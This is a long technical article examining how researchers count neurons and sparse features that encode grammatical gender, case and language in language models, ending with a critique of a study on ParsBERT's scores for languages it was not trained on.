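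Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model itself uses the highest-ranked neurons. They computed the average vector for words with each value of a feature, such as present and past tense. They then shifted the chosen neurons of a present-tense word towards the past-tense average and let the remaining layers predict a word. They counted the change as successful if the model predicted the same dictionary word with a different value of the feature, as when "sleeps" becomes "slept".

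For Spanish gender, the table shows the share of predictions that changed in this way and how many neurons had been shifted when that share stopped growing.

| Layer | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% (50 neurons) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Probeless was usually the weakest of the three in the probing tests, but here it did best in every layer. The Gaussian ranking, which had been the best for small sets, did worst in two of the three layers. So the neurons from which a probe most easily predicts gender are not always the ones that most affect the model's output.

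The test favours Probeless, however, because it moves each neuron by an amount that depends on the difference between the two averages, and Probeless picks the neurons with the largest difference. All three rankings still changed the output far more than random or reversed ones did, so they do identify neurons that matter to the model's output. Setting neurons to zero had much less effect than shifting them.

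Antverg and Belinkov repeated the test on three BERT-type models, each trained for one language. In the second layer of CamemBERT, a French model, shifting ten neurons changed the grammatical number of 51% of the predicted words. In multilingual BERT, it took 60 neurons to change 25%. They attribute the difference to the monolingual models' relative simplicity and smaller vocabularies. French marks number, so we can't infer from this result how a monolingual model would encode a grammatical feature its language lacks.

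### Counts from ten French models

Counts also vary greatly with the model and the method. *What do BERT word embeddings learn about the French language?* (Goliakova and Langlois, 2024) looked for neurons that encode gender and number in ten BERT-type models that can process French. Each model was given single words without context, and only words that its tokenizer doesn't split. The study divided the words into five parts and compared 28 sets of neurons per model, testing on each part in turn. A neuron counted as "stable" if it was in the best set all five times.

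For noun gender, FlauBERT-large had 203 stable neurons out of 1,024, and the smallest FlauBERT had 100 out of 512. A multilingual DistilBERT had 4, and CamemBERT had none.

CamemBERT does represent gender despite its count of zero, since Antverg and Belinkov changed the gender of 29% of its predicted words by shifting ten neurons. The zero probably reflects the method. Even the best sets of neurons in CamemBERT gave only 53% accuracy for noun gender, compared with 90% in FlauBERT-large. Goliakova and Langlois suspect the tokenizer, which splits many common French words and so leaves fewer to test. Their classifier may also be too crude, since it gives equal weight to every neuron in a set. A French model also gets little training on nouns without an article or adjective beside them. A ParsBERT count of zero for German gender could have similar causes.

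### The choice of axes

All these counts take the model's own neurons as the units. Suppose one neuron is 1 for feminine nouns and −1 for masculine ones, and another is 1 for plural and −1 for singular. Rotating the space by 45 degrees mixes the two:

| Noun | Gender neuron | Number neuron | First neuron after rotation | Second neuron after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine plural | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
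| Feminine singular | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Masculine plural | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Masculine singular | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Before the rotation, one neuron gives 1 bit of information about gender and the other gives none. Afterwards, each neuron indicates the gender of half the nouns and is 0 for the other half, so each gives 0.5 bits. A linear probe that uses both neurons still classifies every noun correctly, because subtracting the second from the first gives a positive number for every feminine noun and a negative one for every masculine noun. With 768 neurons, a rotation can spread the information about gender over all of them without changing the accuracy a linear probe can reach.

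Changing a network's other weights can often cancel out such a rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the simplest case. If one layer multiplies its input by W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂, rotating the first layer's output by O and replacing W₂ with W₂O⁻¹ leaves the final output the same. According to *ARO* (2026), the same is true of a whole transformer with a common type of normalisation, if every matrix connected to the hidden vectors rotates with them. Two models could therefore give identical answers to every prompt even if one had a single gender neuron and the other had hundreds of weak ones.

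The axes aren't entirely arbitrary. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, note that the activation functions in feed-forward layers encourage a network to concentrate meaning in single units. An activation function acts on each unit separately, so rotating its input changes the result. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that feed-forward units have preferred axes for this reason, but hidden vectors do not. Yet *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) observes preferred axes in hidden vectors too, and mentions an explanation based on Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts each of the model's weights separately.

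de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how strong this preference is in 12 next-token models. They ran the same 627 sentences through pairs of models and matched each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other. The average correlation between matched neurons was 0.27. After a random rotation of the axes it was 0.25. The drop was small, but it occurred in all 12 pairs. They found a similar decline when they matched neurons with linguistic properties, including word formation and syntax. But the best rotation they could find did better than the original axes, so they call the axes "partially canonical".

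*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) suggests the preference is even weaker. It compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small next-token model, and found that their axes differed by what looked like a random rotation. The two results are compatible if the preference is slight. Either way, a researcher who finds 35 gender neurons in one copy of a model shouldn't expect the same 35 to encode gender in another copy, and the number may not even be similar.

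A study can test how much its count depends on the axes by rotating the hidden vectors at random several times and repeating the search after each rotation. If ten of the model's own neurons reach 90% of the full score but reaching it after a rotation takes 200 axes, the model concentrates the information in a few neurons. If the score rises at a similar rate with and without rotation as neurons or axes are added, the count mostly reflects how the search behaves on any set of axes.

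The alternative is to look for directions instead of counting neurons. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) does this for grammaticality, using the direction from the average vector of ungrammatical sentences to that of grammatical ones. But the number of directions isn't a useful measure of how compactly a model represents a feature. A linear probe never needs more than one direction for two values, two for three genders or three for four cases, however many neurons those directions involve.

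### Ten neurons chosen well and ten chosen at random

An encoding can also be both compact and redundant. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences. They took 50,000 sentences from news and books and corrupted a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probes used the last token's hidden vectors from next-token models with one to nine billion parameters. The researchers then tested the probes on standard sets of sentences that linguists had written or collected.

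To test whether a few neurons could carry a grammatical feature, the researchers joined the vectors from all layers and trained a probe with LASSO, which penalizes the total size of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. They increased the penalty until only 0.01% of the neurons had nonzero weights, then trained an ordinary probe on those neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 4,096 neurons each, 0.01% is about 13 neurons, and across the models it is roughly ten. Probes trained on these neurons still performed well on BLiMP, a large set of English minimal pairs.

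Thirty random sets with the same number of neurons also carried information about grammaticality, but they did worse than the selected neurons, especially when the sets were very small. The selected neurons came from many layers, with the highest concentration in the last one.

A calculation shows how both results can hold. If a neuron's average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are two standard deviations apart, it alone can classify 84% of sentences correctly, assuming the activations for each type follow a bell curve and there are equal numbers of each type. A hundred neurons whose averages are only 0.2 standard deviations apart, and which vary independently, also reach 84% together. Ten of these weak neurons, picked at random, reach 62%. In a model with both kinds, a search would pick the strong neuron first and the accuracy curve would rise steeply, yet the hundred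 weak neurons together would be just as accurate without it.

Ten neurons may be enough to predict a property without being the only ones that carry it, so these results don't necessarily mean the property is "localised" in those ten. LASSO tends to keep one of several similar neurons and discard the others. A researcher can measure this redundancy by removing the ten selected neurons, searching again among the rest, and counting how many times this can be repeated before the score drops.

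Multilingual BERT also seems to encode case, gender and other grammatical features redundantly. In the tests by Stańczak and colleagues, separate probes on 250 random neurons scored 0.70, compared with 0.81 for the full vector. Almost any third of the vector therefore held most of the usable information, although a greedy search could find far smaller sets that also did. Grammaticality is a broader property than gender or case, and a set of ten neurons from all layers isn't directly comparable to 35 from one layer.

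### Compact encodings that arise by chance

A search can find a compact encoding even in an untrained network, so finding one does not show that a model learned it. In an untrained control, each of the six forms of the German singular definite article starts from a vector of random numbers. On any one neuron, *dem*, which is always dative, has a 1 in 6 chance of having the highest value. It therefore has the highest value on about 128 of the 768 neurons, and each of those neurons separates it from the other five forms.

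The separation becomes less clean once the network adds information about position and neighbouring words. But among 768 neurons, a greedy search will probably still find a few that work well, and a study without an untrained model as a control might report them as "dative neurons". This risk is especially high for a Persian model, because a probe's success on German may depend on a few frequent words.

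Torroba Hennigen and colleagues reduced the risk of choosing neurons that only tell particular words apart by excluding any grammatical value with fewer than 100 different word forms in any part of their data. A study of ParsBERT could go further by choosing the neurons on one set of German words and plotting the curve on words made of different tokens. A neuron that separates *dem* from *den* by chance would then not help classify an unfamiliar dative adjective.

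## Counting neurons that respond to one category

Researchers can also score neurons individually and count those that are active mainly for one category. The usual score is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Basirat and colleagues used on ParsBERT. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced LAPE to find neurons that respond mainly to one or two languages in multilingual models. In this section, a neuron is one unit in a feed-forward layer unless noted otherwise.

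### How LAPE works

Tang and colleagues ran Wikipedia text in up to seven languages through several next-token models, using 100 million tokens per language. They counted a neuron as active on a token if its activation function's output was above zero. A neuron's activation probability for a language is the share of that language's tokens on which it is active.

Some neurons are active on most tokens in every language, so these probabilities needn't add up to 1. The method therefore divides each one by their total and takes the entropy of the results:

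p′ₖ = pₖ / Σ pⱼ

LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ log₂ p′ₖ

Here pₖ is the activation probability for language k, and both sums run over all the languages. The score is 0 for a neuron that is active in only one language and highest for one that is equally active in all of them. The table gives examples with three languages.

| French | German | Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.57 bits |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.30 bits |
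| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.58 bits |
| 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.57 bits |

A neuron active on 0.9% of French tokens can get the same score as one active on 90%, because the score depends only on the proportions. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that almost inactive neurons reach low entropy trivially. A neuron active on only one token, in French, would get a perfect score of 0.

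Tang and colleagues therefore required a neuron's activation probability to exceed a threshold in at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in the largest LLaMA-2 model. They then selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, or about 23,000 neurons, and assigned each one to every language in which it passed the threshold. The counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so each selected neuron was assigned to about 1.5 languages on average.

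These neurons affect the model's output. Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons for one language by setting them to zero, then had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the model's rating in Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Raising the activity of the Indonesian neurons increased the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%. But switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French rating from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as much as switching off the French neurons, which lowered it to 2.50.

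A LAPE score also depends on which languages the researcher compares, a limitation that Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of French tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of German tokens. Its score is 0.57 bits, and it looks specific to French. If the researcher adds Spanish and the neuron is active on 90% of Spanish tokens too, the score rises to 1.30 bits, although the neuron hasn't changed.

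### Many weak neurons

LAPE scores each neuron separately, so it can miss information that many neurons carry together. Suppose 100 neurons are each independently active for 60% of feminine nouns and 40% of masculine ones. Each scores 0.97 bits out of a possible 1, so none looks selective. If the two genders were equally common, each neuron alone would identify a noun's gender 60% of the time.

If 100 independent neurons are each active for 60% of feminine nouns and 40% of masculine ones, about 60 will usually be active for a feminine noun and about 40 for a masculine one. A researcher who guesses "feminine" when more than 50 are active, "masculine" when fewer are, and at random when exactly 50 are will be right about 98% of the time. Neurons in a real model are rarely independent, however, and this method becomes less accurate as they become more correlated, falling to 60% if all 100 are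 exact copies of one neuron.

The table compares four invented models, counting a neuron as selective if its score is below 0.5 bits.

| Neurons in the model | Selective neurons | Gender predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One, active for 95% of feminine and 5% of masculine nouns | 1 | 95% |
| 200 exact copies of that neuron | 200 | 95% |
| 100 independent neurons, active for 60% and 40% | 0 | 98% |
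| 100 neurons, active for 50% of both | 0 | 50% |

A model with no neurons that respond to a single gender may still encode almost complete information about gender, or it may encode none. A model with 200 such neurons may just store the same information 200 times. A low count can therefore result from either a very compact encoding or a fully distributed one.

### A count fixed in advance

In practice, the count is even less informative, because Tang and colleagues' method selects the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons, whatever their scores, instead of applying a fixed limit such as 0.5 bits. The largest LLaMA-2 model has 2.29 million neurons, and 1% of that is 22,900, which explains the total of about 23,000. The same method would select 1% of the neurons in a network with random weights, provided enough of them passed the activity threshold.

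Only the division of this total between languages can vary. If one language has very distinctive text, neurons that respond to it can fill the lowest 1% and displace neurons that respond to other languages. The count for German could then fall without any change in how the model processes German.

The 1% cutoff is not a natural boundary either. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tried cutoffs from 1% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model simple questions in one language while switching off that language's neurons and raising the activity of another language's neurons. The model answered in the other language 42% of the time with the 1% cutoff and 55% with the 5% cutoff, so neurons beyond the lowest 1% also influence the output language.

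### Differences that LAPE cannot register

LAPE records only whether a neuron's value is above zero. If a neuron's value is always near 1 for German and near 3 for every other language, it identifies German perfectly. But it gets the worst possible score because it is active on every token in every language.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses the full range of each neuron's values. It measures how much the distributions of those values overlap between two languages, then looks for a language or small group of languages whose values overlap little with the rest. On Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the selected neurons' activity with their average for other languages did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language on Wikipedia text as doing the same to neurons chosen with LAPE.

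The difference between the two methods is clearest in English. Replacing the activity of the 61 English neurons that LAPE found did no measurable harm to the model's English, but doing the same to the English neurons found by the newer method made the model much worse at predicting English text. Between 63% and 72% of the newer method's English neurons had negative average values on English, so LAPE could not detect them.

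This casts doubt on Tang and colleagues' explanation for their counts. They found 836 neurons for English and about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages, and speculated that LLaMA-2 needs fewer neurons for English because English dominates its training data. The newer study used a different model, so it doesn't refute that explanation, but LAPE may have missed many English neurons.

### From languages to grammatical categories

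Basirat and colleagues scored elements of ParsBERT's hidden vectors, instead of feed-forward neurons, for their response to grammatical values such as "dative" or "neuter" as well as to languages.

Zero has some meaning for a feed-forward neuron, because a typical activation function lets large positive inputs through almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to small values. An element of a hidden vector has no such function, so −2 is as strong a signal as 2. Suppose one element is positive for neuter nouns and negative for masculine and feminine ones. It counts as active only for neuter nouns and gets a perfect score of 0. An element with the same values but opposite signs counts as active for masculine and feminine nouns and scores 1 bit out of a possible 1.58. A linear probe does equally well with either element, since it only has to reverse the sign of a weight.

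*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* includes a test that suggests how serious this problem could be. In many recent models, a feed-forward neuron's activation is multiplied by a second number before the neuron passes it on. The product was positive about half the time in every language, so the activation probabilities were nearly equal and gave LAPE little basis for choosing neurons. Each method was scored by dividing the damage to the target language by the damage to the others. When the researchers chose neurons by the product, LAPE's score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 22.8 to 4.5, and the newer method's score fell from 274 to 194. If the elements of a hidden vector are also positive about half the time for every grammatical value, LAPE will have the same problem with them.

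Counts and scores also depend on the number of units and categories. A 1% cut would select about 100 of ParsBERT's 9,984 hidden-vector elements even if the model had learned nothing about case. The highest possible score is 2.81 bits for seven languages, 1.58 for three genders and 1 for two, so a score of 0.9 bits is close to the maximum for two genders but only about a third of the maximum for seven languages.

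This method can also mistake a neuron that responds to a language for one that responds to a grammatical value. A study might combine Russian with three languages that have only masculine and feminine, using equal numbers of masculine nouns from each language and equal numbers of feminine ones. All the neuter nouns would then be Russian. A neuron that responds only to Cyrillic letters, and is active on 90% of Russian tokens, would be active for 90% of neuter nouns but only 22.5% of masculine and feminine ones. If its score is low enough to pass the cut, the method will assign it to neuter, although it contains no information about gender within Russian. Scoring each language separately would prevent this.

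### Script and linguistic structure

Even a neuron that reliably responds to one language may be responding to that language's writing system. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this in four Llama and Gemma models with one to nine billion parameters. They applied LAPE to feed-forward neurons and sparse features, then checked whether it selected the same units after they changed the text.

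In one experiment, a program rewrote text in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Japanese in Latin letters, without changing the words or sentences. If a neuron responded to Hindi as a language, the method should select it in either script. Another experiment kept the script but shuffled the words within each sentence.

Verma and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of units by dividing the number of units in both sets by the number in either. For most languages, romanisation gave an overlap below 0.3, and the romanised text shared almost no units with English. Averaged over languages, the overlap after romanisation was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, compared with about 0.60 after shuffling word order. If each set had 100 units, they would share about 20 units at an overlap of 0.11, 40 at 0.25 and 75 at 0.60. Script therefore affects the sets much more than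 word order does, but the sets overlap more than the paper's phrase "near-disjoint" suggests.

Part of the change after romanisation could come from unfamiliar text, since models are trained on much less romanised Hindi than Hindi in its own script. To check this, Verma and colleagues had the models translate text in both scripts into English and scored the translations for similarity to a reference. For Russian, Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 from Cyrillic and 0.67 from Latin letters, so it could clearly read both. For Hindi the scores were 0.72 and 0.42, and for Japanese 0.67 and 0.14. Unfamiliarity is therefore an unlikely explanation for Russian but remains possible for Japanese.

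The selection procedure may also account for some of the change. Verma and colleagues reran the whole procedure on the romanised text, and LAPE scores depend on all the languages in the comparison. Romanisation doesn't change English text, which is already in Latin letters, yet they report that the method selected some English neurons only in the run with native scripts. These neurons' scores probably changed because the text in the other languages had changed. The same effect could have removed some Hindi neurons that responded to Hindi equally in both scripts.

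Other studies also suggest that script affects which neurons languages share. Chinese and Japanese are unrelated but share many characters, and Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the neurons for the two languages overlapped. When they switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered a question in a mixture of English and Traditional Chinese characters. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found more selective neurons for Hindi (781) and Tibetan (1,492) than for languages in Latin script, and little overlap between the two groups. They also found that Swedish and Danish shared about three quarters of their neurons, but these languages have both a script and a recent ancestor in common, so either or both could explain the overlap.

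The shuffling experiment shows that most of the selected units don't depend on word order, but it gives little evidence about whether any of them respond to case or gender. Shuffling a German sentence destroys its word order but leaves every article and ending in place, so a neuron that responds to *dem* would still do so. Verma and colleagues did find that units selected in both scripts predicted a language's family, syntax and sound system better than units selected in only one, but these are properties of whole languages, not of individual words.

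### Changing the selected neurons

Verma and colleagues then changed the neurons' activity and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. They set the neurons from the shuffling experiment to zero. For the romanisation experiment, they replaced each neuron's activity in Hindi with its average in English, and vice versa. The table gives perplexity in Llama-3.2-1B as a multiple of its normal value, with the result for random neurons in brackets.

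| Neurons changed | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Selected with normal and shuffled word order | 1.12 (0.95) | 2.79 (1.06) |
| Selected only with normal word order | 0.96 (1.04) | 1.08 (0.95) |
| Selected in native script and romanised text | 0.95 (0.99) | 1.05 (0.98) |
| Selected only in native script | 1.50 (0.96) | 0.31 (0.97) |

The value of 0.31 doesn't mean the model got better at Hindi, because its output often switched to English, which it predicts more easily. In Llama-3-8B, the same change multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 7.7.

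The neurons that survived shuffling had a large effect on Hindi. Without them, the model sometimes mixed Devanagari and Latin letters within a word, as one would expect if these neurons help keep the script consistent.

Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons that stay selected when the surface of the text changes matter most for generation. The shuffling results fit this conclusion, but in the romanisation experiment the neurons tied to the native script had by far the larger effects. In their appendix, they describe script-related neurons as the most important, which fits both sets of results better. The results for Gemma-2-2B are harder to use because the random controls were erratic. On Chinese text, setting one random group of neurons to zero cut perplexity to 15% of normal, while doing the same to another group tripled it.

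This is a reason to suspect script first when a model trained only on Persian has many neurons selective for one foreign language, as ParsBERT does for Japanese.

### Sparse features

Counting these neurons is difficult partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activity at one layer as a short list of active items from a much larger set, and then to reconstruct the original activity from that list. Each item, called a sparse feature, corresponds to a direction in the model's activity. A sparse feature is either on the list for a token or not, so "active" has a clearer meaning for it than for an element of a hidden vector.

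*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to sparse features in Llama 3.2 1B. The autoencoders had 131,000 sparse features per layer, of which at most 32 could be active on a token. The researchers kept a feature if it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language, and if no other language reached half of the feature's highest activation probability. Only 540 of about two million features passed. This count depends on the thresholds the researchers chose, but it was not set in advance by a fixed percentage, as the count of 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 was.

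Suppressing one language's sparse features harmed that language, and it affected other languages less than suppressing LAPE neurons did. In Llama 3.2 1B, counting active sparse features identified the language of a text almost as well as fastText, while counting active neurons worked poorly. In two Gemma models, counting features and counting neurons worked about equally well.

A "language-specific" sparse feature may still respond to something else. Andrylie and colleagues classified one feature as Turkish, but it also responded to verb endings in Romance languages. Script also affects sparse features. In every layer of Llama-3.2-1B, Verma and colleagues found little overlap between the features for native-script text and those for romanised text.

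The limits would have to change for grammatical categories. Requiring a response to at least 10% of tokens suits languages, but few German tokens are genitive nouns, so a sparse feature that responded to all of them and nothing else would fail.

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for grammatical categories directly, using an English treebank and sparse features from a late layer of Llama-3-8B. For each part of speech, they trained a probe, ranked the features by their weights in it, and kept adding features from the top of the ranking until 95% of the words in that category activated at least one. This gave 498 features across all the categories. A probe that used only those was about as accurate as one that used all of the roughly 130,000 features that were ever active (87% against 88%). With 498 random features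 instead, accuracy fell to 24%.

No part of speech had its own sparse feature, and the groups often responded to other categories too. They averaged 0.27 on a measure where 1 means a group is active only for its own category and 0.06 is chance. The ordinary hidden vectors also gave slightly better predictions, at 92%, and even the input vectors, which contain no context, reached 88%.

Determiners and other categories with few word forms needed the fewest sparse features. Bondielli and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of abstraction, because a few sparse features that each respond to one word can cover such a category. German articles would raise the same problem, since just two forms, *dem* and *der*, cover the dative singular.

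Some sparse features seem to represent a grammatical value across languages. Solinsky and Pakhomov found one that was active for plural verbs but not for singular ones. The tokens whose probability it raised most included French *sont* ("are") and Italian *hanno* ("have"), both plural. LAPE would score such a feature poorly if the categories were English, French and Italian, and very well if they were singular and plural.

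The same approach would be harder to apply to a model like ParsBERT. An autoencoder learns the directions that best reconstruct the activity it sees in training, so one trained on Persian text might have no sparse feature for a pattern that appears only when the model receives German. If researchers added German text, the autoencoder could learn such a feature from differences in spelling. To check for this, they would need to train another autoencoder on an untrained control model.

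## Case and gender in a model trained only on Persian

Basirat and colleagues wanted to know whether a model of modern Persian retains traces of the languages Persian has been in contact with. Arabic has influenced Persian since the seventh century, and Turkic languages have influenced it since the eleventh. If this contact changed the structure of Persian, a model trained on Persian might handle Arabic and Turkish better than languages that lack this history of contact. The paper dates from January 2026 and appeared that March in the proceedings of a workshop on Iranian languages. Among other properties, they tested case and gender because Persian lacks both.

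### The model and the test sentences

ParsBERT has about 110 million parameters. Its training corpus came from Persian Wikipedia, online magazines, subtitles of TED talks, 13 books and MirasText, a crawl of more than 250 news websites (Farahani, Gharachorloo and colleagues, *ParsBERT*, 2020). MirasText supplied 93% of the 38.3 million sentences. Basirat and colleagues put the corpus at about 3.9 billion tokens, which would imply roughly 100 tokens per sentence. The test sentences average about 21 words in English, so the corpus may contain considerably fewer tokens than that estimate.

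The tokenizer's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, built from the same corpus and limited to about 1,500 characters. Persian needs only a few dozen, which leaves room for Latin letters and perhaps Cyrillic ones if they were frequent enough. Everyday Japanese uses about 2,000 characters, so many of them can't be in the vocabulary.

The test material was the parallel treebanks, which contain the same 1,000 sentences in each language. According to Universal Dependencies' *UD Japanese PUD*, 750 of these were first written in English. The other 250 were first written in German, French, Italian or Spanish, and translators worked from English versions of them. Basirat and colleagues chose eight of the available languages based on their history of contact with Persian. Arabic, Turkish and Hindi have had centuries of contact, English and French have had modern contact, and Russian has had regional contact.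 German and Japanese have had almost no contact, and Japanese served as the baseline.

They ran the sentences through ParsBERT and recorded each token's vector at the input and after each of the 12 layers. At each of these points they measured how much a probe could recover about the token's language, part of speech, case and gender. The scores are normalised usable information, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used LAPE to count selective neurons, which here are elements of the hidden vectors. They assigned each selected neuron to the one language or grammatical value for which it was most strongly active.

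### The scores

The paper shows most scores as heatmaps and gives few exact numbers.

| Language | Case | Gender | Part of speech | Language identity | Neurons for the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.02, rising to about 0.2 | moderate | fourth highest | high | few |
| English | 0.9–1.0 | high | highest | moderate | none |
| French | 0.9–1.0 | moderate | second highest | lower | none |
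| German | near 0 | none | third highest | lower | none |
| Hindi | low | moderate | low | high | few |
| Japanese | 0.9–1.0 | high | low | high | by far the most |
| Russian | near 0 | none | intermediate | high | few |
| Turkish | near 0 | high | intermediate | lower | none |

The high case scores for English, French and Japanese come from the upper layers, and they rise sharply after the first layer. Arabic's case score rises more slowly, and its gender score is the highest among the languages with grammatical gender. Part-of-speech scores hardly change from layer to layer. Information about which language a token belongs to peaks just after the third layer and then levels off.

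More neurons are selective for the instrumental (the case for the means by which something is done) than for any other case. The dative comes second, and the nominative and genitive have few. In nearly every layer, most gender neurons are selective for the neuter. Case neurons are scarce in layer 1, reach a first peak in layer 2, decline in the middle layers and are most numerous in layer 12. Gender neurons also peak in layers 2 and 12. Among parts of speech, adjectives and adverbs have the most neurons, followed by nouns and verbs, while pronouns and prepositions have few.

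### An explanation from the structure of Persian

Basirat and colleagues conclude that only structure shared with the other language carries over from Persian. In their view, ParsBERT learned abstract syntactic roles from Persian. These roles would be useful for English, French and Japanese, where the researchers consider case marking minimal or residual, but of little use for German, Russian and Turkish, which express roles through sets of endings absent from the model's Persian training data.

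They explain gender in a similar way. They argue that two-gender systems follow animacy and natural sex more closely, both of which a Persian model can detect, while three-gender systems depend on arbitrary classes that a model has to learn from word forms. They attribute Arabic's lead to the large vocabulary it shares with Persian.

Contact with Persian explains less than the researchers had hoped. They describe Turkish as having the longest and most intense contact of all the test languages, yet its scores are near zero for case and only moderate for parts of speech. They conclude that parts of speech are largely insensitive to contact, though they add that finer syntactic distinctions might still show an effect.

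The explanation is reasonable if the scores measure what they appear to measure. The objections below come from comparing the scores with the treebanks' label counts and ParsBERT's documentation, not from a published critique.

### High scores without any labels

The Japanese treebank has no case or gender labels. Its description lists grammatical features as "not available", and Universal Dependencies' *UD for Japanese* states that no grammatical features are provided for the language. *UD French PUD* lists gender but not case, though an older version had only four case labels. *UD Turkish PUD* does not list gender.

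Two of the three top scores for case, and two of the three for gender, belong to languages in which there was essentially nothing to predict. The remaining language is English, which marks case and gender only on pronouns. In the English Universal Dependencies data, 798 words (4% of the total) have a case label, and they cover only 42 different forms, such as *he*, *them* and *whose*.

This undermines the explanation for Japanese in particular. Basirat and colleagues write that knowledge of syntactic position carries over to Japanese but not to Hindi, because Hindi marks case with postpositions, small words after the noun. But Japanese also marks roles this way. In the parallel treebank, at least 724 of the 739 Japanese nouns that are direct objects of verbs are followed by the object particle *o*. The two languages differ in their annotation, since 42% of Hindi words have a case label in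 Universal Dependencies and no Japanese words do.

The paper does not explain how it treated words without a label. Japanese would have no defined score if the paper left those words out, or if it labelled them "none" and scored each language separately.

Separate scoring would also make the German result hard to explain. Universal Dependencies lists 10,621 German words with a case label, or 50% of the total after rounding, including nearly every noun, article and pronoun. The entropy of the German labels, counting "none", is 1.95 bits, and separating words that have case from words that don't removes 1 bit of that. A probe that could recognise parts of speech should therefore score around 0.5 on German without distinguishing one case from another. But German's case score is near zero, even though its part-of-speech score is the third highest in the study.

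The remaining possibility is that they labelled the words "none" and measured every language against the entropy of all the languages together. They must have done something like this in the language-identity test, because every Arabic word there has the label "Arabic", so a separate score for Arabic makes sense only in comparison with words from other languages.

### What the label counts predict

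The treebank counts make it possible to calculate what such pooled scoring would give for case. With Russian left out, the entropy of the case labels, including "none", is about 1.29 bits per word for the other seven languages together.

A probe that uses only a word's language and how common each label is in that language would have a loss equal to the entropy of that language's labels. Its score would be 1 − loss/1.29.

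| Language | Words with a case label | Entropy of the labels | Predicted score | Score in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0% | 0 bits | 1.00 | 0.9–1.0 |
| French | 0% | 0 bits | 1.00 | 0.9–1.0 |
| English | 4% | 0.29 bits | 0.78 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Arabic | 46% | 1.55 bits | −0.20 | 0.02 to about 0.2 |
| Turkish | 29% | 1.62 bits | −0.26 | near 0 |
| Hindi | 42% | 1.74 bits | −0.35 | low |
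| German | 50% | 1.95 bits | −0.51 | near 0 |

Setting negative values to zero, as Schröter and Basirat did in their study of gender, brings the prediction close to the published pattern. The same three languages are near the top and the others are at the bottom, with Arabic first among the languages that have a full case system. The probe behind this prediction uses no information about subjects, objects or endings. Russian would almost certainly fall below zero as well, because 48% of its words have one of six cases, according to Universal Dependencies.

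The probe does not even need to recognise French or Japanese very well. If it ignored the hidden vectors and predicted the overall label frequencies for every word, it would give "none" a probability of 77% and score about 0.7 on both languages.

To explain the positive score for Arabic, we also have to assume that the probe can recover half a bit per word about which words have case, which it could do from parts of speech. Arabic's score then rises to 0.19, Hindi's reaches 0.04 and German's stays below zero. Part of speech helps less in Turkish because only 59% of nouns have a case label in Universal Dependencies. Even perfect knowledge of part of speech would supply only about a third of a bit, which leaves Turkish at about zero.

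The agreement shows that the label counts could produce the pattern by themselves. It doesn't prove that Basirat and colleagues scored their probes this way, because that half a bit was chosen to match the Arabic result. Their code, or a sentence on how they treated unlabelled words, would show whether they did.

Pooled scoring would also favour languages with two genders over those with three. In Universal Dependencies, 51% of French words have a gender label, so the uncertainty is about 1.5 bits per word. If the same share of German words had a label, in the proportions that Schröter and Basirat found for German nouns, the uncertainty would be about 1.8 bits. A probe that was equally good at both languages would then score worse on German.

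The claim that two-gender systems follow meaning more closely is doubtful. French makes *table* feminine and *livre* ("book") masculine just as arbitrarily as German assigns gender to nouns for objects. In both languages, nouns for men and women mostly follow sex. If ParsBERT's knowledge of sex explained the French score, it should also raise the German score above zero.

### Why zero is too low for German

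German spelling alone should have produced scores above zero, so the near-zero scores are questionable too, even though they can't be false positives.

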